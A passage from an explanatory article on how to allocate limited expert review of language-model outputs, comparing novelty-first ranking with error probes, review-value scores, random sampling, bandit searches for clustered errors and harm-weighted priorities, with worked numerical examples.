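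Even the better rankings missed many errors. The probe that read the whole answer caught 45 percent of Qwen3-8B's errors in a review of 20 percent of the model's answers. Since about 30 percent of the model's answers were wrong, Gulati and Wunder's formula implies that roughly one in five unreviewed answers was wrong. The probes also did worse when Wang trained them on one set of financial questions and tested them on another. These results may not hold for larger models, which make fewer errors, or for answers in ordinary prose.

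### Finding an error and being able to fix it

Capture counts an error as soon as an expert is given the output, whether or not the expert can correct it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore measured two kinds of exposure in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. The first is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews, which is 1 minus capture. The second also counts reviewed answers that can't be repaired from the available evidence.

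They built 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half were correct and half contained an error that the researchers had planted, such as a changed number or a claim stated too broadly. They compared ranking by the risk of error alone with a "review value", which multiplies the risk by how easy the error is to repair and how serious it is. With a budget of 144 reviews, these were the results:

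| Ranking | Wrong answers nobody reviewed | Wrong answers left after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Risk of error | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Review value | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| Best possible | 60.0% | 60.0% |

With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, any ranking must leave at least 60 percent of the wrong answers unreviewed. Both methods came close to that minimum, but the risk ranking selected about 43 repairable errors and the review-value ranking selected about 102.

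The second column depends on assumptions that favor this result. No human reviewed anything, and the researchers decided in advance which types of error could be repaired, treating wrong numbers, for example, as always repairable and overly broad claims as never repairable. They also set the weights for ease of repair and seriousness by hand. When they raised the two ratings behind ease of repair by 0.2, review value did slightly worse than risk alone (88.8 percent left, compared with 88.1). Review value also left every overly broad claim unchecked and did worse than risk alone when they weighted errors by seriousness.

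A 50 percent error rate is also far from what OpenAI measured in ChatGPT. When Park and colleagues lowered the rate to 5 percent and kept the 20 percent review budget, ranking by risk left only 15.5 percent of wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking by risk thus caught a much larger share of errors than novelty did for Pali translations, but planted errors may be easier to detect than the ones models make themselves.

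In a novelty-first review, if an answer is novel because little has been written about its subject, an expert may have no source to check it against. A familiar mistake, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, usually takes seconds to correct.

### Errors that experts see and miss

Experts also miss some of the errors in the outputs they review. If they spot a fraction $d$ of the errors they are shown, the share of all errors that they find is

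$$\frac{B}{N} \times \text{lift} \times d$$

In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors spot errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 messages with drafts, four of which contained errors, and could edit each draft before "sending" it. The medical reference service epocrates reports in a summary that 13 to 15 of the doctors insufficiently addressed the errors. If that range covers the four errors separately, 25 to 35 percent of the doctors dealt properly with each one.

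The experts in the invented example would correct 30 percent of the 100 errors they see, or 30 errors, which is less than 5 percent of the 650. Random review would correct about 10. If the experts also wrongly changed one in twenty of the 400 right outputs in their queue, they would introduce 20 new errors, canceling most of the benefit.

The rate is very uncertain because it comes from one simulation with 20 doctors and four errors. The doctors were also handling a batch of ordinary messages, and an expert might read an output more carefully knowing that a program had flagged it. But that extra care might not last if three-quarters of flagged outputs turn out to be fine, as in Metzger's estimates.

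Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in medical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Language-model errors may be harder to catch, though, because they usually read smoothly, while a misheard word often makes a sentence read oddly.

According to the same review, omissions may be particularly hard to find because a reader has to notice what isn't there. AI reviewers have this problem too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a model compared clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. When a note contained a planted false statement, the model scored it below the correct version 89 percent of the time. When the researchers had removed a fact instead, the figure was about 52 percent, barely better than guessing.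 Listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note helped, but the best method caught only 37 percent of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6 percent of complete ones.

A novelty score is unlikely to flag omissions. A medical note that leaves out a patient's drug allergy contains only ordinary sentences and looks much like a note for a patient without allergies.

Experts may spot strange errors more easily than plausible ones, which would favor novelty-first review. Suppose that in the invented example they notice 60 percent of errors in novel outputs and 30 percent in familiar ones. With 500 reviews, they would correct 60 errors by checking novel outputs and about 13 by checking outputs at random, so the advantage of checking novel outputs would grow from three times to nearly five. Most of the remaining errors would be in familiar outputs, where users are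 also less likely to notice them.

### No field studies

No published field study appears to have measured novelty-first review by experts working through a real queue. Metzger used translations that models had already marked to calculate what a reviewer would have found, and Wang and Park and colleagues also simulated their reviews. The studies of doctors measured how well people check AI drafts, not how a program chose the drafts.

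A field study would also have to check outputs that the novelty score ranked low. If the service in the invented example reviewed only its 500 novel outputs, it would find 100 errors but could not tell whether five or 550 more remained.

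## Should novel outputs still be reviewed first?

If novel outputs are wrong more often than familiar ones, reviewing the novel ones first finds more errors, even when most errors are in familiar outputs. In the invented example of 10,000 outputs and 500 reviews, a review has a 20 percent chance of finding an error in a novel output and a 5 percent chance in a familiar one, so each review moved from a novel output to a familiar one finds 0.15 fewer errors on average.

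Familiar outputs contain more errors than novel ones (450 versus 200) because there are nine times as many of them. But an expert can still check only one output at a time, so the comparison doesn't change. Missing errors in familiar outputs is therefore not by itself a reason to move the review budget to them.

Whether to keep reviewing down the novelty ranking depends on the error rate of the next outputs, which can be much lower than the average. Suppose reviewers use a finer novelty score and find the same 100 errors in 500 reviews, but 90 of them are in the first 200 outputs. The other 300 reviews find only 10 errors, a rate of 3.3 percent, while 300 reviews of random familiar outputs would find about 15.

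The argument also assumes that the service knows both error rates, that no other score can pick out the wrong familiar outputs, that each review corrects only one error, that all errors are equally harmful, and that all reviews take the same effort. If any of these assumptions is false, moving part of the review budget to familiar outputs may be worthwhile.

### Random checks of familiar outputs

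A service that reviews only novel outputs doesn't know its familiar error rate. Suppose the experts review 300 novel outputs and 200 random familiar ones. On average, they find 60 errors in the first group and 10 in the second, so 70 instead of 100. In return, the service can estimate the familiar error rate. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of the $n$ random outputs that are wrong, an approximate 95 percent interval is

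$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{200}} \approx 0.05 \pm 0.03$$

The error rate among familiar outputs is therefore probably between 2 and 8 percent, or 180 to 720 errors in the 9,000 outputs. That range is wide, but it may be enough to decide whether to hire more experts or stop using the model for some tasks.

The service needs far fewer checks to find out whether reviewing novel outputs first is a mistake. Familiar outputs should come first only if their error rate is above 20 percent. If their rate were 20 percent, 30 random checks of familiar outputs would find two errors or fewer only about 4 percent of the time. At the true rate of 5 percent, they would do so about 81 percent of the time. Using these 30 checks on familiar outputs instead of novel ones would mean finding only four or five fewer errors.

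A service can also make a few random checks every day. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of using language models to label text, describes a method that mostly picks texts where a program predicts errors but picks 10 percent of its sample uniformly at random for stability. If 50 of the 500 reviews went to random familiar outputs, the service would find about 92 or 93 errors instead of 100. After 20 such days it would have 1,000 random checks, and the interval around its estimated error rate for familiar outputs would narrow to about 1.4 points either side if the true rate stayed the same.

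Very small samples can be falsely reassuring. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts checked a language model's decisions about data from clinical trials. They agreed with 35 of the 40 decisions in which the model reported the least confidence, and with all 24 decisions they picked at random from the rest. But if 12 percent of the rest had been wrong, 24 checks would still have found no errors about 5 percent of the time. The sample therefore can't firmly rule out an error rate close to the 12.5 percent found among the low-confidence decisions.

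An AI model could label all the familiar outputs, and experts could check a random sample to correct its labels. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tests a method of this kind. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled every session as a success or a failure, and the researchers collected true labels for a random sample of about 10 percent of sessions. In one version, they also collected true labels for the sessions Luna was most unsure about. Luna's labels were right 81.56 percent of the time.

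A labeller with that accuracy may not help when errors are rare. Suppose the service takes the AI's estimate of the familiar error rate and adds the average correction from 200 expert checks. The AI would be wrong on about 18 percent of familiar outputs, and its mistakes vary more than the errors the service is trying to count. The interval would extend 5 to 6 points either side of the estimate, compared with 3 points if the service used only the expert checks. A more accurate labeller, or a method that gives the AI's labels less weight, would narrow the interval.

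### Finding denser groups of errors

Reviewers might be able to use another score to find a group of familiar outputs with an error rate above 20 percent. In the invented example, the score would need a lift above 4 among the familiar outputs.

Wang's tests on financial questions show how well a score can pick out errors among answers that a model repeats. About 23 percent of the answers that Qwen3-8B gave consistently were wrong. Among the 5 percent of these answers that a probe of the model's internal states rated most suspicious, 79 percent were wrong, or 3.4 times the overall rate. In the invented example, the same increase would bring the error rate among the most suspicious familiar outputs from 5 to 17 percent, still slightly below the rate for novel outputs.

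But that comparison probably underestimates what a probe could do. Lift can't exceed 1 divided by the error rate, so no score could have had a lift above about 4.3 on Qwen3-8B's consistent answers. At an error rate of 5 percent, the limit is 20. Gulati and Wunder's probe had a lift of nearly 10 on Gemma 3's school arithmetic, where 6.1 percent of answers were wrong. If a probe did as well on the 9,000 familiar outputs, the 450 with the highest scores would contain about 220 errors, more than twice as many as in 500 novel outputs.

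A probe needs marked answers from the same task and access to a model's internal states, although Tan and colleagues' method can use the internal states of a second, open model instead. When Wang applied a probe to a different set of financial questions, the probe usually did worse than signals such as asking the model whether its answer was right.

### Searching with a bandit algorithm

A service without marked answers can look for groups of errors while it reviews. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for finding a classifier's confident errors, or unknown unknowns, with few checks. The method needs only the inputs, the classifier's labels and its confidence.

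Their main example is a classifier that learned from pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. It could tell these apart by colour alone, so it confidently labels a white dog as a cat. All pictures of white dogs are likely to produce the same error, so finding one such error is a reason to check the others. The method assumes that errors cluster in this way and that the available features, such as colour, can separate the clusters.

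The method first collects every input that received a chosen label, such as "cat", with confidence above 0.65. It then works as follows:

1. A program finds simple descriptions that many inputs share, such as containing a certain word or a certain patch of an image.
2. It picks descriptions one at a time until they cover every input. It prefers short descriptions whose inputs resemble each other in both features and confidence and differ from the inputs in other groups.
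3. An expert checks one random input from each group.
4. For each group $i$, the program calculates the score below, and the expert checks a random input from the group with the highest score. This step repeats until the budget runs out.

$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{N_i}}$$

Here $\bar{u}_i$ is the average reward from the group so far, $N_i$ is the number of checks in the group and $N$ is the number in all groups. The reward for a check is 1 if it finds a confident error and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for the expert's time. The second term is a bonus for groups with few checks. This is called a bandit algorithm, after slot machines, because a gambler faces the same choice between a machine that has paid well and one that might pay better.

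Suppose there are three groups, and ignore the charge for time:

| Group | Checks | Errors found | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 1.07 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The expert checks C next, because two checks provide little evidence about it. If four more outputs from C are right, its score drops to 1.03 while A's rises to 1.10, and the expert returns to A.

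Lakkaraju and colleagues also gave a group's older results less weight as its unchecked inputs ran out. A result from when the group had 80 unchecked inputs counts half as much once only 40 are left, because the experts may already have found most of the group's errors.

They tested the method on film reviews, subjective and objective sentences, Amazon reviews, and pictures of cats and dogs, checking up to 20 percent of the confident inputs. Confident errors were more concentrated in their groups than in random groups of the same sizes. Entropy, which is lower when a few groups contain most of the errors, was 32 to 37 percent lower. On all four sets, the complete method came closer to the best possible total reward than checking random inputs or the least confident ones.

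Lakkaraju and colleagues also compared the bandit with two novelty-first methods. One checked the inputs with the greatest average distance from the training data, and the other those farthest from their nearest training example. Both did worse than the bandit, although they used the training data and the bandit did not. This is direct evidence against using the whole review budget on the most novel inputs when errors cluster. But in three of the four datasets, the researchers had removed particular kinds of example from the training data, which makes clusters of errors likely. In the fourth, the classifier learned from electronics reviews and then labelled book reviews, which is a real change of subject.

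### Finding the same error again

The bandit has an incentive to keep returning to a group where it has found errors. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, looked at the first five errors that an ideal bandit would find in the pictures of cats and dogs. Most were pictures of similar-looking tabby cats near a cage.

Bansal and Weld criticised the reward for three reasons. It gives as much credit for an error almost identical to earlier ones as for a new kind of error. It doesn't reward finding out how far a group of errors extends. It also treats an error on a very rare kind of input as equal to one on a common kind. They proposed rewarding a set of errors for how much of the data it helps to explain:

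$$U = \sum_{x} c_x \max_{s \in S} \text{sim}(x, s)$$

where $x$ is any input in the search, $c_x$ is the classifier's confidence in its label, $S$ is the set of confident errors found so far, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two groups of 50 inputs, all with a confidence of 1. Inputs in the same group have a similarity of 0.8, and inputs in different groups have a similarity of 0. The first error found adds 49 × 0.8 + 1, or 40.2. A second error in the same group adds only 0.2, while an error in the other group adds another 40.2. Lakkaraju and colleagues' reward would be 1 for each.

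Bansal and Weld's algorithm checks the input with the highest expected gain, then updates its estimate of how common errors are in that input's group. They rebuilt the four tests, because the original code and data weren't public, and measured the new reward:

| Data | Gain over the bandit | Share of the reward achievable if the errors were known |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 24% | 63% |
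| Film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

Bansal and Weld scored the bandit on a goal it was not designed for, so these results don't show that it finds fewer errors. The better reward depends on what happens after the review. If experts correct each output separately, finding 50 similar errors is 50 times as useful as finding one, and the bandit's reward is appropriate. If developers want to know what kinds of mistake a model makes, five pictures of tabby cats are much less useful than five different failures.

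### Tests on language models

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for new errors near those already found. The search started with 40 random Wikipedia paragraphs, and GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions about each. If a model got more than half of the questions about a paragraph wrong, the search moved to similar paragraphs. It also dropped starting points whose related paragraphs were easy for the model.

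On average, eight models answered 38 percent of this method's questions incorrectly, compared with 30 percent for AutoBencher, an existing program that builds difficult tests from Wikipedia topics. When Song and colleagues instead picked new paragraphs at random at every step, the error rate hardly rose as the search continued. So errors cluster by subject to some extent, and finding one helps to find others. But Song and colleagues acknowledge that the starting paragraphs limit where the search goes. They also trained a small model to predict which questions would cause errors, and it was less than 70 percent accurate.

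*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) splits its budget between a broad search, which writes questions on subjects unlike those it has already tried, and a local search, which writes variations on an earlier question. The program chooses what to explore next with almost the same formula as Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit. It uses novelty to choose where to look and the errors found there to decide whether to continue.

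The errors that Huang and colleagues found in DeepSeek V3.2 fell into 10 clusters, compared with 4 for errors on existing tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 19 and 4. The noise rate, apparently the share of errors that fitted no cluster, was between 32 and 51 percent for the five models with published figures. The balance between broad and local search had no consistent relationship with the error rate, so these results don't suggest a fixed share of a review budget to set aside for novel outputs.

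Both programs write new questions and can always ask more about a subject that causes problems, but experts reviewing a queue have to choose among answers that users have already received. A service could group those answers by subject and use a bandit algorithm to choose between the groups, but Song and colleagues and Huang and colleagues did not test this.

### Correcting an error everywhere

A familiar error may be one of many copies. If a chatbot has told 90 users that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an expert who finds one of those answers can help the service correct all 90. In the invented example, 5 percent of familiar outputs and 20 percent of novel ones are wrong, so reviewing a familiar output is worth more if each familiar error found leads to more than four corrections and each novel error leads to only one.

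Suppose 90 of the 450 familiar errors are copies of this one mistake and the other 360 are all different. A random sample of 200 familiar outputs has about an 87 percent chance of including the mistake. If the service reviewed that sample and 300 novel outputs, and corrected every copy of the mistake once it found one, it would correct on average about 78 copies, 8 other familiar errors and 60 novel ones, or 146 in total. Reviewing 500 novel outputs instead would correct 100 if every novel error were different.

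A program can also easily count copies of an answer before anyone checks it, by grouping identical or nearly identical answers. An expert can then check one answer from each of the largest groups. An answer that 90 users received takes no longer to check than one that a single user received. Grouping needs care, because the same words can be right for one question and wrong for another.

Some evidence suggests that a few kinds of mistake can account for a large share of errors. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes simple filters that recognise invalid outputs. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters writing MLIR, a format that compilers use to represent programs, the best three filters caught 51.7 percent of the errors. One of them caught 35 percent just by looking for three operations that don't exist. But these operations would look novel compared with a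 list of valid ones, and a compiler could find them without an expert. The result is therefore good evidence that errors repeat, but weaker evidence about errors that look familiar.

Novel errors can repeat too. If a news event leads 50 users to ask the same new question and the model answers them all wrongly, all 50 answers will look novel compared with an archive that predates the event, and one correction could fix them all.

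Correcting an error everywhere also requires a fix that works. Editing a stored answer or adding a filter is simple, but changing the model is harder. Huang and colleagues trained two models on errors that their program had found. The models improved on questions prone to error, with the largest gains at about 150 to 200 training examples, and their results on general tests stayed stable. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) describes a similar approach, in which people or a language model use known confident errors to predict others and then write training examples for them. This approach reduced the number of confident errors by BERT, an older language model used as a classifier.

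### Time and harm

Novel outputs may take longer to review because experts have to search for sources. If checking a novel output takes 15 minutes and checking a familiar one takes 5, an expert finds 0.8 errors an hour among novel outputs and 0.6 among familiar ones. Reviewing novel outputs first is still better unless they take more than four times as long to check. Park and colleagues account for this in their formula for review value by dividing by the cost of a review, but they gave every review the same cost in their main experiments.

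Errors also differ in how much harm they do, which can be a reason to review novel outputs first. If a service often gives the wrong refund deadline, its staff have probably seen the complaints and know roughly how much harm the error does. They have no such record for an answer about combining two medicines that nobody had asked about before.

Suppose every familiar error does one unit of harm. Most novel errors do the same, but 1 in 200 does 1,000 units. The average harm from a novel error is then about 6 units, and reviewing a novel output is worth 24 times as much as reviewing a random familiar one, instead of 4 times. The service might not know this, because even after finding 100 novel errors, it would have a 61 percent chance of never having seen a severe one.

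Familiar errors can do more harm in total if they reach more people. The value of a review per hour is roughly the chance that the output is wrong, multiplied by the number of outputs that one correction would fix, the harm per error and the number of reviews an expert can do in an hour. Here are four invented cases:

| Output | Chance it is wrong | Outputs corrected | Harm per error | Minutes per review | Harm prevented per hour |
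|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random familiar answer | 5% | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Novel answer with ordinary risks | 20% | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Novel answer with rare severe risks | 20% | 1 | 6 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Familiar answer that 30 users received | 5% | 30 | 1 | 5 | 18 |

The service can count copies, time its experts, and estimate the error rates from random checks. The harm from a rare severe error is much harder to estimate, and a different guess could reverse the order of the last two rows. If such an error did 5,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, reviewing the novel answer would prevent about 31 units an hour.
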